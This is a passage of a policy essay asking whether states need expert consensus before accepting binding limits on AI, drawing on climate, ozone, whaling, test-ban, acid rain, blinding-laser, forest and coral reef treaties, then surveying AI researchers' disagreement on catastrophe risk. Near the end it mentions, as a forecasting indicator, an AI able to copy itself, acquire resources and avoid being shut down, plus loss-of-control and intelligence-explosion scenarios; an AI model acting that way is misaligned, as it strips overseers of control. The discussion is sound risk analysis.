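Climate treaties without binding targets still create duties. A party to the Paris Agreement must submit a target every five years, take measures aimed at reaching it, and report on its progress. The International Court of Justice said in a 2025 advisory opinion that states may not choose any target they like. But a state that misses its target despite a genuine effort has not broken the agreement, whereas a developed country broke the Kyoto Protocol if it missed its target.

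So binding force did not rise with scientific confidence. But three treaties are too few for a statistical test, and they cover different countries. Kyoto's targets applied to fewer than 40 industrialised states, while nearly every state joined Paris. By 2015 China emitted more than any other country, and a treaty that bound only the older industrial powers would have left most of the world's emissions uncontrolled. A government could reasonably have preferred weak duties for everyone to strict duties for a few. The table shows that very high confidence was not enough to make states accept binding targets, but not that better science made them less willing to act.

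The wording in the table also concerns only whether people were causing the warming, not how to stop it. Grundmann notes that scientists working with the IPCC had already estimated by 1990 that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by more than 60 per cent to stabilise the climate at existing levels. The Kyoto Protocol asked developed countries for a cut of 5 per cent.

The negotiations between 1997 and 2000 offer a better test than the table because the governments involved stopped arguing about the science. Before Kyoto, opponents of strict limits had cited scientific uncertainty. When delegates met in The Hague in November 2000, according to Grundmann, the European Union and the United States did not seriously disagree that people were changing the climate or that a response was necessary. The talks still failed, because the two sides could not agree how far a country might meet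 its target by trading emission permits or planting forests instead of cutting its own emissions.

American politics also gives reason to doubt that more scientific certainty would have brought binding limits. In July 1997, months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Neither condition concerned the science. The Clinton administration endorsed the IPCC's findings and signed the protocol, but never submitted it to the Senate. When George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001, he cited incomplete scientific knowledge, but he also repeated the Senate's objections to the exemption for developing countries and the cost to the United States.

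The same obstacle affected the wording of the Paris Agreement. Shortly before the final session, American delegates insisted that developed countries "should", instead of "shall", set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. "Shall" would have created a new legal obligation, which would probably have needed the Senate's consent.

### Would there have been a treaty without the IPCC?

But the IPCC's effect should arguably be judged against a world without it, in which there might have been no climate treaty at all. The dates give this some support. Hughes writes that the IPCC's first assessment, published in 1990, gave governments a common scientific understanding as a basis for negotiating the Framework Convention. The UN General Assembly opened those negotiations the same year, and states signed the convention in 1992. The earlier advisory group had led to nothing comparable.

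Governments were already interested in a climate treaty before the IPCC existed. When the General Assembly endorsed the new panel in 1988, it asked for recommendations on what a climate convention might contain. A conference of scientists and officials in Toronto had called that summer for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Political demand for a treaty therefore helped to create the IPCC, and nobody can say how far governments would have gone without the panel.

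The reply is most convincing for the Framework Convention and weakest for binding targets. Negotiators needed a common account of the problem, and without one the opponents of a treaty could have kept disputing that the problem existed. This supports a modest version of the third link in the claim about AI, that states do not accept limits without a shared understanding of the risk. It does not support the fourth, that states would accept limits if they had that understanding, because they had it on climate change and most of them still accepted no binding target.

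### Haas and Grundmann on the IPCC

Matthew Paterson wrote in 1996 that in the IPCC "we can see the epistemic community at its most organised", but Haas came to doubt this. Haas (2004), in *When does power listen to truth?*, criticised the panel's intergovernmental character. According to Hughes, Haas sees the IPCC as governments' attempt to regain control, because scientists had pushed climate change up the diplomatic agenda faster than governments liked. Haas's later work with Casey Stevens also argues that scientists produce usable knowledge only when they work apart from political decision-making.

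In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and recommended stronger management, more transparency and a more consistent treatment of uncertainty. The panel adopted many of these proposals, but Haas still concluded in 2018 that the whole project remained "subordinated to state concerns" about the domestic cost of dealing with climate change.

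Most scholars of the IPCC now prefer to call it a boundary organisation, meaning an institution that works between science and politics and is accountable to both. On this view, government involvement makes scientific findings useful to officials, and arguments between delegates over a sentence are a normal part of the process. Hughes finds the concept helpful but thinks Haas's criticism cannot be dismissed, because governments have become more involved as the stakes have risen. She leaves open whether their involvement produces knowledge they can use or merely helps them delay.

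If Haas is right to doubt that the IPCC is an epistemic community, its failure to bring about binding limits does not count against his theory. He has a reason for this doubt besides protecting the theory, since governments nominate the IPCC's authors and approve its summary. But his doubt does not defend the four-link claim about AI, which requires only that governments hold a common view of the danger. The IPCC supplied one whether or not its authors meet Haas's definition.

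Grundmann calls the IPCC an epistemic community and thinks that creating it was a mistake. In his view, its founders learned the wrong lesson from ozone, because they copied the joint assessment but neglected the public alarm. The IPCC discouraged its authors from speaking out. When drafts leaked to the press in 1999, for example, the leaders of one working group told authors to answer journalists with "no comment". Sceptics, some of them paid by industry, spoke freely and dominated the debate in the American media. Grundmann argues that American voters therefore never put their government under the pressure that reluctant European governments had faced over CFCs.

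Grundmann's evidence is again a count of newspaper articles. Around four climate conferences between 1995 and 2001, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published 158 reports on the greenhouse effect and the *New York Times* published 83. The overall gap fits his argument, but for Kyoto alone the American paper published 53 and the German one 50. US coverage was therefore no weaker than in Germany at the conference that produced binding targets, and it made no difference to the Senate. Grundmann calls the lesson he draws speculative.

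He also rejects the usual explanation, that CFCs were a small business whereas fossil fuels power the whole economy. He says Europe was replacing fossil fuels, so the size of the problem cannot explain American reluctance. But he concedes in a note that only Britain and Germany had made significant progress in cutting carbon dioxide, largely because Britain closed mines and the East German economy collapsed. Neither country had shown that deep cuts were cheap. Americans also emitted almost five times the world average per person. No oil company led its industry as DuPont had led the CFC producers. BP accepted gradual cuts in May 1997, but not all of the industry followed.

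Grundmann's negative conclusion is better supported. Governments restricted CFCs while the science was incomplete and failed to agree on climate measures after they had accepted the science. Differences in cost explain this contrast at least as well as differences in publicity, but scientific consensus is not the main factor in either explanation.

### Does consensus hide the worst outcomes?

Other critics argue that seeking consensus steers the reports toward the most probable outcomes, because authors can agree on those more easily than on unlikely disasters. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist and IPCC author, and his colleagues made this case in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They wrote that governments now needed a full account of what remained uncertain more than they needed confirmation that warming was real. An agreed range of numbers tends to stick in policymakers' minds,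 even if the authors left a process out of the calculation because they understood it poorly.

Their main example was sea level. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Most of that would come from seawater expanding as it warms and from melting glaciers, which models could represent reasonably well. Ice sheets can also raise the sea by sliding into it faster. Scientists had recently observed glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica speeding up, but their models could not predict how far this would go, and the projected range excluded any further acceleration. The summary said this and gave no upper limit. The 2001 report, whose highest figure was 88 centimetres, had calculated its range differently, and many specialists had become more worried by 2007. But a minister comparing the two ranges could easily have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

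Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, extended the criticism in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013). They reviewed earlier projections and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes, including sea level rise. They attributed this mainly to the culture of science, in which researchers value restraint and distrust dramatic claims, and so demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a reassuring one. If this is right, excluding governments from the approval session would not eliminate the bias. The IPCC has not underestimated every change, however, and its forecasts of average temperature have held up well.

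There is a serious case for the IPCC's caution. In 2007 it had no accepted method for calculating how fast the ice might disappear, so any figure would have been a guess presented with the panel's authority. The same report also showed the risk of overstatement. It wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the resulting scandal led to the InterAcademy Council's review, which found the IPCC's reputation at risk. Sceptics had already accused two scientists of altering the 1995 report to make it more dramatic. Grundmann considers the charge unjustified, but it still damaged the panel's public standing. Haas adds that scientists who are candid about their disagreements may weaken the authority that makes governments listen to them.

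These are good reasons not to invent a number, but they do not justify giving a range that readers will mistake for the full extent of the danger. In 2021 the IPCC avoided both errors. It gave a likely range for sea level rise and added that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out, though it had low confidence in this figure. Governments approved the sentence. A consensus body can therefore report an unlikely disaster if its authors are allowed to describe what they cannot quantify with confidence. A similar panel on AI would need that freedom even more, because nobody has a tested model of how people might lose control of an AI system.

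## Have states signed binding treaties while scientists disagreed?

States have accepted binding limits several times while experts disagreed about how serious the harm was or whether the limit was necessary. They banned most kinds of nuclear test in 1963, voted to end commercial whaling in 1982 and agreed to cut Europe's sulphur emissions in 1985. States have also refused limits that scientists recommended with little dissent. In all these cases, though, experts accepted that the activity could do harm, so the cases are an imperfect guide to a danger whose existence is disputed.

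### Sorting the cases

The table sorts ten decisions by what experts believed and what states did. A case counts as agreement only if most of the relevant experts agreed at the time both on how serious the harm was and that preventing it required the kind of limit proposed. This strict standard puts the Montreal Protocol of 1987 in the bottom row, because scientists agreed on the chemistry but not on how much ozone would disappear or how deep a cut was necessary.

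| | States accepted a binding limit | States did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts mostly agreed** | Full CFC phase-out, 1990; blinding lasers, 1995 | Antarctic whale catches at the level scientists advised, 1964; national climate targets, 2015 |
| **Experts disagreed or did not know** | Nuclear tests, 1963; commercial whaling, 1982; sulphur emissions, 1985; 50 per cent CFC cut, 1987 | Forests, since 1990; coral reefs, since the 1990s |

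Every cell contains at least one case, so by this standard states have signed binding treaties without expert agreement and have declined to sign them when experts agreed. The number of cases in each cell isn't meaningful, because the table lists well-known cases rather than a representative sample.

### Nuclear tests, 1963

Governments dealt with a technical dispute by leaving it out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

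The reason was partly that underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes. An explosion in the open air scatters debris that other countries can collect, but an underground explosion is detected mostly by the shaking it causes. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 control posts around the world, with some inspections, would be enough to monitor a ban on explosions above roughly five kilotons. Within months, new American data suggested that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. American physicists then calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large cavern. Soviet scientists rejected these claims, and a joint working group broke up in late 1959 without agreement.

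The dispute mattered because it affected how many inspections a full ban would need. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. This gap was at least as much political as technical. Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies, and no seismologist could have proved that five was the right number. A ban on only the tests that countries could detect from abroad needed no inspections, and negotiators finished that treaty in under two weeks.

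Experts also disagreed about the harm from low doses of fallout. They agreed that heavy fallout was dangerous, because an American test in 1954 had injured Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen. But the chemist Linus Pauling predicted that the thin fallout spreading around the world would cause many thousands of cancers and birth defects, while the physicist Edward Teller thought such small doses might do no harm. Governments banned the tests while experts still disagreed about this.

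The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons, because it still allowed underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground, and each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. A treaty that limits only what experts can verify may leave much of the danger in place.

### Sulphur emissions, 1979–1985

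In the late 1960s the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from other countries' chimneys was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. Western European countries confirmed in 1977, through joint monitoring, that large amounts of sulphur crossed borders. Two years later, European and North American governments signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, a framework convention in which they promised to reduce pollution as far as possible but set no numerical targets.

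The damage was harder to establish than the movement of the sulphur. Britain's state electricity company questioned whether a given cut in emissions would reduce the acid in Norwegian lakes by a similar amount. West Germany opposed controls until 1982, when it changed its position after reports that its own forests were dying. Researchers disagreed about what was killing the trees, and the general collapse that some of them predicted did not happen.

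Twenty-one states nevertheless signed a protocol in Helsinki in 1985 that required each of them to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount it sent abroad, by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Nobody had calculated that 30 per cent would save the lakes. States adopted a second protocol only in 1994, and it started from estimates of how much acid the soil and water in each area could tolerate.

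The 1985 sulphur protocol is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the states that signed it already expected to meet the target. Britain, Poland and the United States, all large emitters, refused to sign. British ministers cited the uncertain science, but Britain also burned a great deal of coal, and the wind carried much of the resulting sulphur to other countries. Countries that could comply cheaply were more willing to act on incomplete evidence than those that could not.

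### Whaling, 1964 and 1982

Whaling appears twice in the table because the International Whaling Commission first rejected a limit that its scientists had recommended and later imposed one that they had not. The 1946 convention that created the commission requires it to base its rules on scientific findings. The commission can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a government that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change. Gambell, the commission's secretary, doubts in his history *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (1993) that states would have accepted the convention without this right to object.

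At first the commission had little science to use. In 1961 it appointed three specialists in animal populations, all from countries that did not hunt whales in the Antarctic, and later added a fourth. They applied methods from fisheries research to the catch records to estimate how many whales remained and how many the fleets could take without shrinking the stocks. The commission had said it would bring the Antarctic limit into line with their findings by 1964. That year, the whaling countries would not accept so large a cut, and the other members would not vote for a limit well above what the evidence supported. At a special meeting in 1965, the members agreed to lower the limit over three years.

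Peterson (1992), *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, from the same special issue as Haas's article, finds that cetologists, the scientists who study whales, shaped particular decisions only in the period just after this deadlock. Industry managers had more influence than they did before the late 1960s, as did environmental campaigners after the early 1970s. Peterson argues that even when others were stronger, the cetologists could rule out extreme choices, and that they helped to prevent the heaviest catches in the 1940s and 1950s and the strictest forms of protection later.

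In 1972 a UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission's scientific committee agreed that a ban on hunting every stock had no scientific justification. Two years later the commission adopted a compromise procedure that classified each stock by abundance and set catch limits accordingly.

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. According to the staff report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982), Norway's commissioner objected that the proposal did not meet the convention's requirement for scientific findings. The commissioner for the Seychelles, which had proposed the ban, said that politics had increasingly subverted the science and that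 some countries had withheld or falsified data. If he was right, governments had helped to create the uncertainty, and waiting for scientists to agree would have rewarded them for it.

The ban's supporters won their majority by bargaining. They delayed the ban for three years, and in the closing hours the commission set catch limits for 1983 about 6,000 whales higher than its technical committee had recommended. The supporters also chose to set a separate limit of zero for each stock, which shifted the burden of proof to whaling countries. Those countries would now need a three-quarters majority to reopen the hunt for any one stock, the same majority that supporters of protection had previously needed.

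Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union filed objections, so the decision did not bind the countries it was mainly aimed at. The United States could still put pressure on them, because under American law a country that undermined the commission's rules would lose at least half of its fishing allocation in American waters, and the president could block its fish exports to the United States. Peterson considers American efforts to secure compliance central to the outcome.

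The weak scientific basis may have made the whaling ban harder to sustain. Bailey (2008) argues that a norm against commercial whaling never became firmly established, partly because no epistemic community emerged to support it. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) describes a polarised body that paid little attention to scientific advice after environmentalists became dominant, although better science had earlier helped make it more protective. Experts may therefore matter more for keeping a limit than for adopting one, but whaling is a single case, and the whaling countries had economic and cultural reasons to resist any ban.

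### Blinding lasers, 1995

States banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them on a significant scale. In Vienna in October 1995, they adopted a protocol to an existing convention on inhumane weapons. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and forbids states to transfer them to anyone.

The case belongs in the top row because the medical question was simple. Between 1989 and 1991, the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military experts. The specialists agreed that a laser could destroy the retina almost instantly and that medicine could not restore the lost sight. Governments therefore knew what the weapon would do without relying on a forecast or a disputed model. They argued about whether blinding a soldier was worse than killing him, which medical evidence could not decide.

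But armies also gave up little under the ban on blinding laser weapons. They could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if such a laser blinded someone by accident. The United States had been developing weapons of the prohibited kind and opposed a ban until only weeks before the conference. Its other weapons could do most of what it gave up. Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons often cite this precedent, although autonomy has many more military uses than blinding lasers do.

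### Forests and coral reefs

Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist, examined whether experts' knowledge of a problem's effects on other countries helps explain whether states make a treaty on it. His *Science and international environmental policy* (2006) compares two environmental problems on which states made treaties, ozone loss and air pollution, with two on which they did not, deforestation and the decline of coral reefs. In *International Nonregimes*, Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) reported that, for forests and reefs, scientists' knowledge of how far the problem had gone mattered less than their knowledge of its consequences across borders.

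The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publishes detailed and reliable figures on how fast forests are disappearing, and governments agree that the rate is unsustainable. Yet they have negotiated since 1990 without producing a binding convention. One panel met four times between 1995 and 1997 and produced some 300 nonbinding proposals for action. Scientists could not reliably show how the loss of forest in one country harms others. Brazil could therefore argue that its forests were a national rather than a global resource. Even Canadian diplomats, who wanted a treaty, conceded that each country could deal with the problem through its own policies.

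We cannot tell from the forest case how much this gap mattered, because a treaty also faced many other obstacles. The United States and Brazil led the opposition. Logging and farming interests were strong, and a treaty would have imposed the heaviest duties on the countries with the most forest. More research on cross-border harm would not have removed any of these obstacles.

Coral reefs provide a better test because most of the usual obstacles to a treaty were missing. No organised interest opposed protection, and drug companies and tourist businesses had reasons to support it. The United States, Japan, France and Australia paid for international initiatives. Scientists and environmental groups repeatedly asked for action. Still, governments never began to negotiate a treaty. They instead formed a partnership to share information and promote local projects, and its members preferred to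 keep it informal.

The scientific reports on reefs gave data on the extent and causes of the decline but omitted its consequences. Scientists knew that a dying reef harmed people nearby but were doubtful about wider effects. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that governments had no clear reason to accept obligations to one another. Another critic partly blames how the research was organised. *Paradise lost* compares reef science with acid rain research, where scientists took less than a decade to develop methods policymakers could use, partly because they avoided arguments over technique.

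Governments may have judged the reefs correctly. If the damage is mostly local, national laws may be enough, and the absence of a treaty does not show a failure of knowledge or cooperation. The finding is therefore more about whether a problem gives states a reason to regulate each other than about uncertainty in general. That fits the acid rain case, where states signed the 1979 convention after scientists had traced the sulphur across borders but still disagreed about the damage. It fits climate change less well. Governments accept that emissions anywhere warm the whole planet, but most have still not taken on binding targets. Knowledge of cross-border harm may be necessary for an environmental treaty, but it is not enough.

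### How much agreement is necessary?

The experts behind a treaty need not agree on everything. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes the American specialists who developed the idea of nuclear arms control as an alliance of several factions that shared common ground against rival thinkers and policies. Their ideas first influenced the American government, then spread to the Soviet Union, and became the basis of the 1972 treaty limiting ballistic missile defences.

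That treaty rested on an abstract argument. If one country could shoot down incoming missiles, its rival could build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. In a crisis, the protected country might also be more tempted to strike first, and its rival might attack early for fear of this. If so, both sides would be safer with their cities exposed. Nobody could test this argument, and some experts rejected it.

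In Adler's account, a government can act on a coalition's advice while other specialists still dissent. The coalition's members must agree enough to recommend a policy, and officials must choose its ideas over its rivals'. This account weakens the second link in the claim about AI because it implies that a divided field could still produce a shared understanding of the risk.

However, governments sometimes favour experts whose advice suits them, and both superpowers had good reason to avoid an expensive race in missile defences. Adler does not think the balance of power explains the treaty, and he emphasises that officials learned new ideas about nuclear war. But officials could have chosen those ideas because they found them persuasive or because the ideas suited their interests.

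The factions and their opponents all accepted that nuclear weapons could destroy cities. Experts also agreed on the basic danger in the other cases where states signed treaties amid disagreement. They knew that radiation kills, but disputed how many people would die from low doses of fallout. They also accepted that hunting could wipe out a whale stock, though they disagreed about whether every stock needed protection. If agreement that an activity can cause serious harm were enough to put a case in the top row of the table, the bottom left cell would be empty.

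The cases are good evidence that states can accept limits while experts disagree about the size of a danger, its timing or the best remedy. But they don't show that states would do so while many leading experts doubted that the danger was real, which matters a great deal for the comparison with AI.

### Studies of many treaties

Selecting individual cases involves a good deal of judgement. Two groups of researchers tried to reduce its influence by rating many treaties on the same questions. They studied regimes, the rules and institutions that states create to deal with a particular issue.

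Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues compared 14 regimes in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002). For each regime, they assessed how much the interests of the states involved conflicted, how good the available knowledge was, how much capacity the regime had to solve problems and how well it had worked. Regimes performed worse when states' interests conflicted, and poor knowledge reduced performance most in those cases. They found the ozone regime effective, the European air pollution regime mixed and the whaling regime ineffective.

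For *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes* (2006), Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn built a database of 23 regimes from specialists' answers to a standard set of questions. They found that understanding of a problem generally improved once a regime existed, partly because regimes organise monitoring and research. So when a successful treaty coincides with good knowledge, the treaty may have produced some of that knowledge. The expert panels that states set up under the Montreal Protocol are an example.

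These results make it plausible that better knowledge helps, particularly where states have opposing interests, as they do over AI. But both studies mainly measured how well regimes worked after states had created them, so we can't infer from either whether disagreement among experts prevents states from creating one.

### The treaties that never came about

One clear case of a treaty signed without expert agreement is enough to disprove the claim that states need such agreement before they accept limits. But a collection that contains only treaties cannot show whether agreement makes a treaty more likely, because it leaves out the problems on which states did nothing. Even if experts had agreed in 20 of 23 treaty cases, they might have agreed just as often on those problems.

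Dimitrov and colleagues make this criticism of research on regimes in general, which they say "has no control groups". They point out that Underdal himself had warned of a bias towards positive findings. A factor present in every success may also be present in every failure. For example, researchers consider epistemic communities very important to environmental treaties, but such communities were also active on coral reefs, where no treaty followed.

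It is hard to decide which failures to add, because states have no treaty on countless subjects, and studying why they have none on street litter, for example, would teach us little. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore propose counting only problems on which cooperation could benefit all the states involved and at least one other condition favours a treaty, such as pressure from campaigners or support from the most powerful state. They also require that at least three countries have national policies on the problem, and AI would meet all these criteria.

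They then separate problems on which states never tried to negotiate, such as coral reefs, from those on which talks have stalled, such as forests, and those on which states gave up. The untried cases are the easiest to overlook, since they leave no draft treaties or conference records, and the hardest to interpret. Governments may never have started talks because experts had not convinced them of the danger, or because they knew that a powerful state would refuse. Studies of existing treaties underestimate the importance of scientific agreement in the first case and of politics in the second.

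In most of the non-environmental cases that Dimitrov and colleagues describe, politics seems to explain why states made no binding agreement. The United States and the European Union both stood to gain from common rules on data privacy, but neither wanted to change its domestic system or burden its own companies. Non-nuclear states have repeatedly asked for binding controls on tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges. In 1991 Washington and Moscow each promised to reduce theirs, but without a treaty, inspections or a declaration of how many they had. Scientific uncertainty about what these weapons do doesn't explain why the promises never became binding.

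## What do AI experts disagree about, and by how much?

AI researchers disagree most about how probable a catastrophe is. Published estimates range from zero to near certainty, and in one study the median answers of two groups of forecasters differed by a factor of more than 100. Researchers also disagree by decades about when AI will match people at most work. They come closer to agreeing that a danger exists. Experts in the disputes over nuclear fallout and whaling had accepted from the start that there was a danger.

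### How many experts think the danger is real?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, questioning authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. The latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but records answers from December 2024. According to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 51 per cent of respondents put at least a 10 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

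Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A person can agree with that and still think a catastrophe very unlikely, so the result shows only that most of these experts take the possibility seriously.

Yann LeCun puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, and some researchers in each AI Impacts survey have given the same answer. Many who accept the danger worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, while 46 per cent were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main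 concern.

Experts can also seem to agree because they give the same probability for different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 specialists, asked about harm over the next five years and counted more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion as catastrophic. A single bad hurricane can cost that much. The specialists put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported this figure a few lines below Geoffrey Hinton's 10 per cent estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

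*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that AI could wreck global institutions and kill billions of people without causing extinction, which would require some further process that reached all the survivors. The paper adds that a probability of extinction is uninformative without a time frame and stated assumptions. Many of the best-known estimates lack both.

### How would it happen?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, so their dispute is among specialists.

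Hinton starts from the lack of precedent. "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us," he told the BBC in September 2026, as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He thinks such a system could design viruses, carry out cyberattacks or cause chaos just by talking to people, but he does not claim to know which is most likely. Bengio worries most about agency, meaning that AI systems increasingly act on their own instead of only answering questions.

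LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, but he denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He argues that evolution gave humans that drive and that engineers need not build it into machines. He expects engineers to make AI safe much as they made jet engines safe, by testing designs and correcting faults. He also thinks that language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, understand too little of the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, and that nobody yet knows how to design the superhuman AI that some people fear losing control of.

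Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a normal technology. They expect it to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public bodies adopt new methods slowly. That would give people time to keep control by familiar means, such as audits, restricted access and systems that shut down safely when they fail.

Field found a similar division among his respondents, between those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

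The argument about one possible mechanism, an intelligence explosion, has become more precise. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would speed up AI research so much that years of progress would take months or less. When AI Impacts asked about this idea for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), half of the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong and 29 per cent thought it was probably right. Ten years after that survey, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) made a detailed case that it could happen. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

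They describe a loop in which AI systems take over research tasks, in effect giving a company many more researchers. These produce better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. But discoveries become harder to make as the easy ones run out. A quantity called *r* measures the balance between these effects. It is usually defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1.

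Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after AI did all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. They admit that the data are limited and their model is simplified. Progress could also stall for lack of computing power. If experiments need proportionally more of it as AI models grow, the available data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause explosive progress. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed.

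The paper does not establish a consensus, because people who reject an argument rarely sign a paper defending it. It does identify measurements that could settle part of the dispute, but only the AI companies can make most of them.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers made similar predictions up to the point at which AI systems become developers in their own right, but their predictions diverged after that.

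### How probable is it?

The table lists the main surveys that asked for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how well people predict events, ran the 2022 tournament. It recruited specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
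| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 researchers | Long-run effect "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | Not comparable |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 researchers | The same | 5% | Not comparable |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | Middle 90 per cent gave 0 to 70% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers in all | The same as in 2023 | 10% | About a quarter gave 25% or more |
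| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters | Middle 90 per cent gave under one in a million to 37% |

The median answer in the AI Impacts surveys doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably changed less than that. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10.

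The spread of answers matters more than the median. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the source of the 2023 figures, Kauk asked 241 language models the same question the researchers had answered. The models' answers clustered around 10 per cent, and the researchers' answers varied five times as much. Kauk thinks the models mostly reproduce an average of what people have written. An official who asks a chatbot about the risk could therefore conclude that experts agree.

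Only about 10 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its 2024 survey replied, and those who did may be unusually worried. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, considered how much this could matter when he discussed the previous round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, a reported share of 40 per cent who saw at least a 10 per cent risk would mean a true share of about 20 per cent. The same correction would reduce the 51 per cent in the 2024 survey to about 26 per cent, which is still a substantial minority.

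The bias could also go the other way. According to Portfolio, the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

Wording affects the answers too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, depending on the version of the question. The median was 10 per cent when the question asked only about catastrophes resulting from human inability to control AI, but 5 per cent when it asked about AI catastrophes of any kind. These medians are inconsistent, because the broader category includes the narrower one and so cannot be less likely. Respondents apparently found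 the danger more plausible when the question named a cause.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions emphasise extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replies that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern. The question is worth asking, but the answers are hard to use because, without a specified scenario, two researchers who both write 10 per cent may have different events in mind.

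### Why don't forecasters persuade each other?

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament debated for months and could win money for persuasive arguments, but the gap between experts and superforecasters hardly narrowed. This suggests that they did not disagree mainly because they had not heard the other side.

The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a two-month study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The participants read each other's arguments, questioned specialists and looked for events that would change their minds. At the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics, both close to where they had started.

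The two groups expected broadly similar developments up to 2030, so waiting a few years would not show which was right. The most useful test they found was whether evaluators would discover, by 2030, an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups' forecasts. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at about 30 per cent and the worried group at about 40 per cent. The dispute is therefore partly about how soon a disaster might happen.

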